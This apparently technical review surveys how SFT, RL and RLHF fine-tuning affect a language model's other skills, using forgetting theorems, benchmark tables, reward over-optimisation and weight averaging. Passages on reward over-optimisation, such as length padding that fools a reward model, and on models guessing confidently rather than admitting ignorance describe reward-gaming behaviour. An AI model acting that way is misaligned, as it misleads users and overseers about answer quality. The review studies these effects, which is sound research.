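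In the main theorem, the learner starts out perfect on the old task and has no style preferences. The new task's average prompt is not zero, and the teacher favours one wording more strongly for one meaning than for the other. Under these conditions, a short period of SFT causes errors on both tasks, while RL causes none.

The errors that the theorem guarantees can be very rare. In one example, each meaning has six wordings, the average new prompt has length 2 and is at right angles to the average old one, the teacher's strongest preferences differ by 0.5, and the difference between the starting meaning weights has length 1. At the longest training time the theorem covers, the guaranteed error rate is about one old prompt in 8,000. The actual rate may be higher, but the proof alone doesn't show that style could account for losses of 20 or 30 points.

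The errors are also temporary. With small enough steps, continued SFT eventually brings the error on both tasks back to zero, whereas in the two-mode model, SFT keeps removing old behaviour. The SFT results of Shenfeld and colleagues look more like this continued loss of old behaviour, though their curves combine many separate runs and don't follow one model over time.

Simulations of eight tasks in sequence support the mechanism within this setting. With sampling noise almost removed, RL made no errors, while SFT made some at every learning rate. The gap disappeared when the teachers had no favourite wordings or when the average prompt was zero. With only 25 prompts per task, RL also forgot, but less than SFT at every learning rate.

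RL has a perfect record only when the model starts without preferences, which no real language model does. Policy gradient strengthens whichever right answer is already most likely, as the example with four answers shows. RL could therefore also tie one wording to the new prompts, although it would be a wording the model already preferred.

### What the models leave out

None of these models allows training to change the features a network computes from a prompt. The selection theorem covers only the answers to one question. The two-mode learner stores old and new behaviour in separate parameters, linked only by their shares of probability. The style learner uses the same weights for both tasks, but it has only one layer, and its features stay fixed.

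These theories leave out features that different skills share. Fine-tuning can change how each layer of a language model processes every kind of prompt. A feature that helps with legal questions might also help with mathematics, so adjusting it for legal questions could harm mathematics, even if the model still identifies the mathematics prompt correctly and fine-tuning hasn't made any particular wording more likely. French's review attributed the collapse of the small addition network to this kind of sharing.

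## When does reinforcement learning with a correct reward still damage other skills?

Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. both found that RL with a verifiable reward did little damage to other skills. RL on tens of thousands of mathematics problems has had less predictable side effects, even though a program checked every answer and the reward was correct.

### Mathematics training that helped elsewhere

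Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released reasoning models on 12 benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, four other reasoning, such as coding and planning, and four skills that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. To calculate an index for each model, the team divided the average relative gain in each of the other two groups by the relative gain in mathematics and multiplied by 100. An index of 50 means scores rose half as much as in mathematics, and a negative index means they fell while mathematics improved.

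The paper gives this index for each of 15 models. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8. But all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which had more instruction-following skill to lose.

Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems, either by SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B or by GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows average scores in percent.

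| Benchmarks | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL in other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

RL improved the average in all three groups and changed the network's internal activations less than SFT did. SFT helped with other reasoning but more than halved the average on the remaining tasks. The SFT model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contains false information. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in a form the test accepts, which would explain part of the drop.

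### Nearly the same problems, different side effects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They used GRPO to train the same Qwen3-14B base model and an instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 problems from the same collection. They also trained Qwen on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The table gives some of their scores in percent.

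| Benchmark | Qwen: start | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: mathematics and code | Gemma: start | Gemma: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
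| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Qwen got worse on six of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Gemma on ten. On eight of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse, though some of these changes were smaller than one point. Both models got worse at following instructions and spotting false answers, and on two safety tests.

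SFT was still much worse. Qwen scored lower on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on all of them, and their IFEval scores fell to 22.0% and 23.9%. Both SFT models scored zero on a science test that allowed only 4,096 tokens per response, so some of these losses may have occurred because the models reasoned at length and ran out of tokens before answering.

Adding coding problems to the training data improved contest mathematics and planning as well as programming, and restored some of the lost safety performance. But instruction following and tool use fell further, so broader training data did not reduce the damage to every skill. Cheng and colleagues trained on each mixture only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference another run would reproduce.

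The studies' results also conflict for the one model they share. Huan and colleagues found that RL raised Qwen's IFEval score from 69.2% to 70.0% and its HaluEval score from 35.7% to 40.7%. Cheng and colleagues saw both scores fall by more than six points. Cheng's run was longer, at 200 steps instead of 140, but reached only 33.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7% in the earlier run. Training length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict.

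Differences in testing also matter. Before RL, the Qwen model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in the first study and 54.3% in the second, but after RL it scored about 65% in both. The 55-point gain in the first study may mostly reflect the model learning to give answers that the test could parse, rather than better planning.

### How a favoured strategy spreads

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to changes in the strategies a model uses. A strategy here is the main idea of a solution, such as simplifying a formula or searching through every case. They sampled 16 responses from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after the mathematics training, and had another language model group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

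For example, one programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Of the starting model's 16 responses, eight ran a binary search over a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 used the binary search.

RL adds strategies to the samples as well as removing them. About 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples, so many of these strategies may have been rare in the starting model rather than new.

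To show how such a change could affect other tasks, Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. It represents each prompt by a fixed list of features, and training on one prompt affects others that share its features. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$ are the models before and after training, the probability of strategy $z$ on a new prompt $x'$ follows

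$$\pi_t(z\mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}.$$

The product runs over the training prompts $x_i$. The fraction measures how much more or less likely the strategy became on $x_i$, and $c(x',x_i)$ measures how much the features of $x'$ and $x_i$ overlap. The overlap is 1 for identical features and 0 for unrelated ones, and it can be negative.

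Suppose a model can either write out a derivation or answer directly. On a single mathematics problem it starts with a 50% chance of each, and only derivations earn the reward. RL raises the chance of a derivation to 95%, which multiplies its odds by 19. The target task is answering questions about a passage, where only direct answers work, and the starting model gives one 70% of the time. The chance of a direct answer after training depends on the overlap:

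| Overlap with the mathematics problem | Chance of a direct answer |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 91% |
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 1 | 11% |

With an overlap of 0.5, the model loses half its accuracy on the passage questions, although every reward in training was correct. Accuracy on a task that needs derivations, with the same overlap and starting preferences, would improve from 30% to 65%. Small overlaps also add up, so a hundred such training problems with an overlap of 0.005 each would have the same effect as one with an overlap of 0.5.

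This could explain why Qwen and Gemma respond differently to the same problems, since they start with different strategies and represent prompts differently. It may also explain why SFT does more damage, because RL can reinforce any strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT reinforces only those the teacher used. However, RL's advantage depends on a small KL penalty. The theory predicts that without one, the working strategy with the highest starting probability will crowd out the others.

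The clearest case of a lost strategy comes from the Qwen model trained on mathematics and code. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. After RL, all 1,024 programs ran out of time, even though average accuracy across all the programming problems rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. The reward gave partial credit for each of ten tests passed, which may have favoured simple programs that work only on short inputs.

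Other experiments support the idea that RL mostly changes a few choices about how to proceed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to contest problems, but replaced its token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

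In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two Qwen models to satisfy constraints such as length and format, with a program checking compliance. The models increasingly began mathematics solutions with "Answer" instead of a derivation, and they solved fewer contest problems even with up to 32 attempts at each. Forcing them to open with a derivation raised the number they could solve. At least part of the damage therefore came from a poor choice of opening, and the models could still solve problems by derivation.

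The evidence for the strategy theory is less direct for the losses Cheng and colleagues set out to explain. They counted strategies on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, where Qwen's accuracy rose, but not on the instruction-following or tool-use tests, where it fell. They also didn't measure the overlaps between real prompts, so the theory can explain either a gain or a loss but can't yet predict which will occur.

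One of their examples fits the theory only loosely. Asked for facts about axolotls, the trained Qwen model called the right tool with the right arguments but failed to stop there. It carried on as if it had received a reply and repeated the call, so the test marked it wrong.

### Instruction following after mathematics training

Mathematics training does not always reduce instruction following. Wei and colleagues also trained their two models on mathematics alone, and the average IFEval scores rose by 6.5 and 7.9 points. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports six comparisons of IFEval scores before and after RL with known correct answers. The scores rose in five and fell in one, from 57.3% to 47.4%.

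A model's average score can rise even as it stops solving some prompts. In the models of Wei and colleagues, the share of IFEval prompts with at least one compliant response in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 and 11.4 points. Prompts that the models had sometimes got right moved towards consistent success or consistent failure. A user who asks once benefits on average, but a later round of RL would have fewer successful responses to learn from.

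In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, in which models must solve a problem while obeying instructions about the solution. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems with one to three added constraints, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. They trained four Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics. SFT used 18,000 correct solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and RL rewarded correct answers. The table shows the percentage of MathIF problems on which each model satisfied every constraint, whether or not its answer was correct.

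| Model | Start | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Both SFT and RL reduced compliance in all four models, but most of the evidence against RL comes from the general 7-billion-parameter model, which fell from 67 compliant responses to 44. The other three lost only two, four and eight, but they had so few compliant responses at the start that their counts could not fall much. Three of the SFT models satisfied the constraints on exactly 33 problems, which may be roughly the number that ordinary solutions satisfy by chance.

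The format reward added a small bonus for separating the reasoning from the answer with special markers. In the general 7-billion-parameter model, this bonus prevented most of RL's damage even though it didn't reward any of the tested constraints, but the model's mathematics improved less.

Longer answers may make instructions harder to follow. Fu and colleagues continued RL on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, giving no reward to responses over a length limit, which they varied. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance with instructions rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but accuracy on other mathematics benchmarks fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and mathematics accuracy rose to 39.8%. Limits of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens left compliance close to its original rate. The highest and lowest compliance rates are only 20 problems apart, so this is modest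 evidence of a trade-off.

### Losses that need no training

A model may follow instructions less well after mathematics training because training damaged the skill, or because the model now reasons at length before answering. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reasoning alone by giving the same models the same instructions, with and without a request to reason step by step, and scoring only the final answers.

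IFEval scores fell in all but one of the models, though the size of the fall varied:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |

The weights were identical in each pair, so none of these losses comes from forgetting. Some are larger than the 6.6-point drop that Cheng and colleagues found in Qwen after RL. Someone comparing a model before and after training can therefore mistake a change in how much it reasons for damage to its ability to follow instructions.

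Reasoning helped with some constraints, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and overlooked a word limit, or added a helpful explanation to a response that was supposed to be only a quotation. Li and colleagues also measured the models' attention to the words of the constraints while they wrote their answers, and found less of it after reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, a separate classifier that decided when to use reasoning raised the score back to 69.7%.

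Fu and colleagues found a similar effect without retraining. When they repeated the constraint at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could therefore already follow many of the constraints it had been ignoring. Their training experiments compare each model only with its starting point, so the losses in those experiments may combine damage from training with the effect of longer reasoning.

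Reasoning doesn't have to reduce a model's compliance with instructions if training also rewards compliance. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained models to reason before responding and rewarded them for satisfying constraints. This improved their ability to follow new kinds of instructions.

### Adding a reward for instructions

If mathematics training harms instruction following because the reward ignores instructions, rewarding both should help. The nearest test comes from Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, who mixed instruction rewards with rewards for correct mathematics and science answers. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval, while its average on six general benchmarks stayed at 52.0%. Its scores on two mathematics contests fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.9% and from 38.7% to 36.0%.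 The main comparison has no run with mathematics and science rewards alone, so it doesn't measure how much damage the instruction rewards prevented. (How to combine several rewards is a larger problem.)

Wei and colleagues (2026) applied rewards for instruction following and mathematics one after the other, and neither order worked well. After instruction training, a model got either all or none of its 32 attempts right on most mathematics problems. The share of problems with mixed results was 33.6% and fell to 1.6% after 20 steps of mathematics training, which left GRPO with very little to learn from. When mathematics came first, instruction training sharply reduced the earlier gains in mathematics. A strong KL penalty mostly preserved those gains but led to the smallest improvements in instruction following.

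Wei and colleagues also measured how often a response was both correct and compliant. On MathIF, the results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Correct | Compliant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics reward | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Instruction reward | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

Each reward improved its own target and barely changed the other. If correctness and compliance were independent, the values in the last column would be 9.0%, 11.9% and 16.2%, which are close to the measured ones. This gives little evidence that solving a problem correctly makes a model much less likely to obey the constraints. The results were similar on *ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark with instructions about the reasoning itself. The best model in its original tests followed those instructions less than 25% of the time.

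Instruction training can also improve a model's mathematics. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on instruction prompts, using another language model to score responses against checklists. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), RL taught models to decide which instructions take priority. One reasoning model gained 16.4 points on IFEval with little change in mathematics. Rewarding a model for following instructions therefore doesn't always teach it to skip derivations, although it did in the experiments of Wei and colleagues.

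### Where the reward gives no signal

These losses can occur because a reward can measure its target task correctly without measuring what other tasks need. A mathematics checker gives a correct solution the same reward whether or not the solution follows an instruction to avoid commas. A program that checks only format gives full marks to a wrong answer in the right format. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward, and performance on other tasks improves or declines depending on whether that behaviour suits them.

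Reinforcement learning with a correct reward can cause forgetting even within the target task, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is correct. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models can later fail problems they had mastered, because updates from other problems keep changing the model. Their method, ReMind, returns mastered problems to the training batches before much forgetting accumulates, and it reduced forgetting without sampling more answers per step. Once the model fails some of its attempts at a returned problem, the reward can correct it. Skills missing from the training problems get no such correction, however much they deteriorate.

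## Does pressure from the reward itself do the harm?

The reward in RLHF is less reliable than one from a program that checks answers. RLHF's reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so its scores can misrepresent the quality they are supposed to measure.

Training against a reward model can lower benchmark scores through over-optimisation or forgetting. In over-optimisation, the model learns to write answers that the reward model overrates, so the reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted falls. If labellers slightly prefer longer answers, for example, the model may learn to pad. Forgetting can happen even if the reward model is accurate. For example, a model trained on English conversations can get worse at translating French because nothing in the reward depends on French. A lower score could come from either problem, but a better reward model would fix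 only over-optimisation.

### The RLHF objective

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ is the model after SFT. The average of the log ratio is KL(tuned, start), so $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The last term is ordinary pretraining on text $z$, mixed into the RL updates with strength $\gamma$.

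The team used PPO, an RL algorithm that resembles GRPO but uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. They called the models "PPO" when $\gamma$ was zero and "PPO-ptx" otherwise.

The KL penalty and the pretraining term both limit how much training changes the model. The penalty applies only to the model's answers to the RL prompts, which all came from users of OpenAI's API, while the pretraining term applies to general text that may be unrelated to those prompts.

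### What InstructGPT lost and regained

The next table gives scores for the largest models (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and RTE tests whether it can tell if one statement follows from another. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
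| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Plain PPO scored almost 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below on translation. Mixing pretraining data into the PPO training recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. The HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. The mixing hardly changed how often labellers preferred the model's outputs, which is what RLHF was meant to improve.

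The reward did not cause all of these losses. On HellaSwag, the SFT model had already lost 5 points, and the PPO model scored slightly higher than the SFT model. On translation, SFT accounts for a little over a third of the gap between GPT-3 and PPO. But the SFT models in the table were trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, while PPO started from models trained for two passes with 10% pretraining data. PPO's starting models had probably lost less, in which case RL caused more of the loss than the table suggests.

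The DROP results are quite different without worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, SFT 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so most of the loss came with SFT, and pretraining data restored little of it. Part of the loss may come from a change in answer format. DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference such as "25 to 44", so a chatty full sentence containing the right answer can get less than half marks.

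Raising the KL penalty worked much less well than adding pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and measured the KL from the original GPT-3. Even at 100 times the default strength, the penalty did not fully restore SQuADv2 and DROP, though it caused a large fall in reward. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more did restore them. (The team chose the coefficient using these two tests, which favours it a little, but translation and HellaSwag also recovered.)

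Among models that already had the pretraining term, labellers gave the best ratings to those trained with a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to those trained with no KL penalty or with the strongest one. So the pretraining data mainly protected skills outside the reward, but a moderate KL penalty still helped by protecting the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

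### When a higher reward means worse answers

Measuring over-optimisation takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 comparisons and used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to score well on a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

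The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For RL, a simple formula fits the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned},\text{start})}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If a model is at its best at a KL of 10 nats from the starting model, the formula predicts that by 74 nats it will be no better than before RL.

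Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so training could go further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that other settings might give a different result.

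The curve depends on the method, however. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, reaches a given gold score with much less KL than RL does. The team therefore advises against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting the objective for answer length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but it did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

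The gold model scores answers to the same kind of prompts the language model trains on, so these results don't show whether training made the language model forget an unrelated skill such as translation.

### Preference training can help or hurt mathematics

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested a wider range of skills. They started with Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it by DPO on 14 preference datasets. They measured reasoning as the average of the scores on GSM8K and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

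The starting model scored 47.8% on reasoning. Seven preference datasets raised the score, six lowered it and one left it unchanged. The lowest result, 46.0%, came from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest, 50.9%, came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated several aspects of each answer separately. Other skills varied much more. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, lowered coding from 45.1% to 37.7% and safety from 91.8% to 58.1%. The damage from preference training therefore varies with the dataset, and some of it comes from what the preferences favour.

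PPO scored an average of 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning across five datasets. Most of this difference came from one dataset, Nectar, where PPO reached 51.2% and DPO 45.8%. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain their higher scores more than any improvement in reasoning ability does.

The quality of the reward model also mattered. PPO with a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised Tülu 2's GSM8K score from 46% to 53%, and a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same preferences raised it to 58%. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set, the best model reached 62%. But PPO with the smaller reward model gave worse results on mathematics prompts than on the general prompts that reward model was trained on, so prompts from the target task don't help much if the reward model can't score the answers accurately.

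Ivison and colleagues increased the pressure from the reward in two further experiments. In one, they weakened the KL penalty, which raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the GSM8K score. Overall performance fell more with the smaller reward model. In the other, they trained their best model for three passes through the prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score improved throughout, while its IFEval score peaked after about half a pass, its GSM8K score peaked after one, and its MMLU score barely changed.

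These results look more like lost skills than over-optimisation in Gao's sense, because the quality the reward was supposed to measure kept improving. GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judges AlpacaEval 2. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 scores would have kept training after mathematics and instruction following began to decline.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

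Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared ways to keep the reward while losing less of the model's other abilities. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the current model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it further on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

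As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. The losses were very uneven, with the team's charts running from about 5 to 30 points for translation but covering less than two for common sense.

The model trained on its own fresh answers, much like Chen and colleagues' models, which forgot little under Iterative-SFT. A likely reason for the different result is that a learned reward nearly always ranks one answer above the rest, so it can keep changing the model long after there is nothing useful left to learn. Choosing the best of $n$ answers gives a distribution whose KL from the current model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 2.5 nats for 32 answers. This KL is the same in every round, even if all 32 answers are good. With a verifiable reward, keeping only the right answers gives a KL of only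 0.1 nats if the model is already right 90% of the time.

The team tested early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights or to the model's predictions, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. All of these reduced the damage, but also the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave nearly the best trade-off everywhere. It also beat a KL penalty in PPO by a wide margin, though the team reports that comparison only for reading comprehension.

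Averaging did worse than replaying pretraining data on reading comprehension, but better on common sense and translation, even though the largest replay runs used four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. Those 400 million pretraining tokens were only about 0.03% of what the model had seen in pretraining, so they may have included few examples of some skills. This doesn't contradict the InstructGPT results, because Ouyang and colleagues did not test averaging.

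Lin and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified classifier. Suppose that the models before and after RLHF each rely on $n$ weak features, and that each feature fails with probability $p$. When two tasks are similar, the averaged model can use both sets of features for either task. Its accuracy then depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_{\text{shared}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shared}}$ is the number of features the two models have in common. If they share none, averaging is as good as doubling the number of features. If they share all of them, it adds nothing. When the tasks are unrelated, one model's extra features don't help with the other model's task.

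This suggests that averaging should work best in the early layers, which handle features that many tasks need. To test this, the team divided the model's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the other skills. Just undoing some of the training would not be expected to improve both. The classifier in the theory has only one layer, though, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

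Simple geometry may also contribute. Suppose that the reward is highest at the tuned weights and falls off quadratically around them, while damage grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights. Moving 20% of the way back to the starting weights then loses 4% of the reward gain and removes 36% of the damage. If training moved the weights in a straight line, early stopping would do just as well, but it did worse in these experiments.

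The recommended mixing ratio is 0.2, which reduced the losses without lowering the reward. (The published formula makes this the tuned model's share, but the result makes more sense if it is the starting model's.) A refined version uses a different ratio for each part of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a Mistral-7B model trained by DPO, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. These are small improvements over the tuned model, and the comparison doesn't show how much Zephyr had lost through tuning. Averaging also failed on some of the released models that Harmon and colleagues tried to merge.

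### Rewards that make guessing pay

A reward can also do harm when it is accurate but leaves out something users want. A right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 math problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Refusal rates were much higher before training than after, when the models refused at most 8% of unanswerable word problems and at most 16% of unanswerable factual questions.

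The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made by removing a needed fact or introducing a contradiction, and rewarded only refusals on these. Three of the models now refused 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 70% to 99% of the factual questions. The smallest, a mathematics model, still refused only 4% of the word problems.

A short calculation shows what this reward encourages. Suppose that a question has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and that the model would solve it with probability $p$ if it does have an answer. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so refusing pays when

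$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

If all the training problems have answers, $u$ is zero and refusing never gives a higher expected reward than answering. If 10% are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing gives a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below about 11%. Training should therefore cause some loss of accuracy on hard problems. Accuracy fell by up to 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 10 points on a contest with 40 problems, but hardly changed on MATH.

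It is less clear whether the models learned to recognise what they don't know. All five tests with answerable questions were in mathematics or physics, so a model that refused every factual question could still have scored very well. In a checked sample, about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems were flawed, for example because they still had an answer.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions and state how confident they were. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model by GRPO, without a KL penalty, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the needed paragraphs were missing. The table also gives averages over six other tests. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

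| Reward | Trained task: accuracy | Trained task: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward left accuracy on the other tests intact but made calibration there somewhat worse. The model's calibration errors, 0.37 and 0.46, are the same as its error rates, as they would be if it claimed complete certainty in every answer. Calibration on the trained task improved only because more of the confident answers were right.

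The alternative reward adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R - (q-R)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. This reward increases with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30% confidence, and −0.4 if it states certainty.

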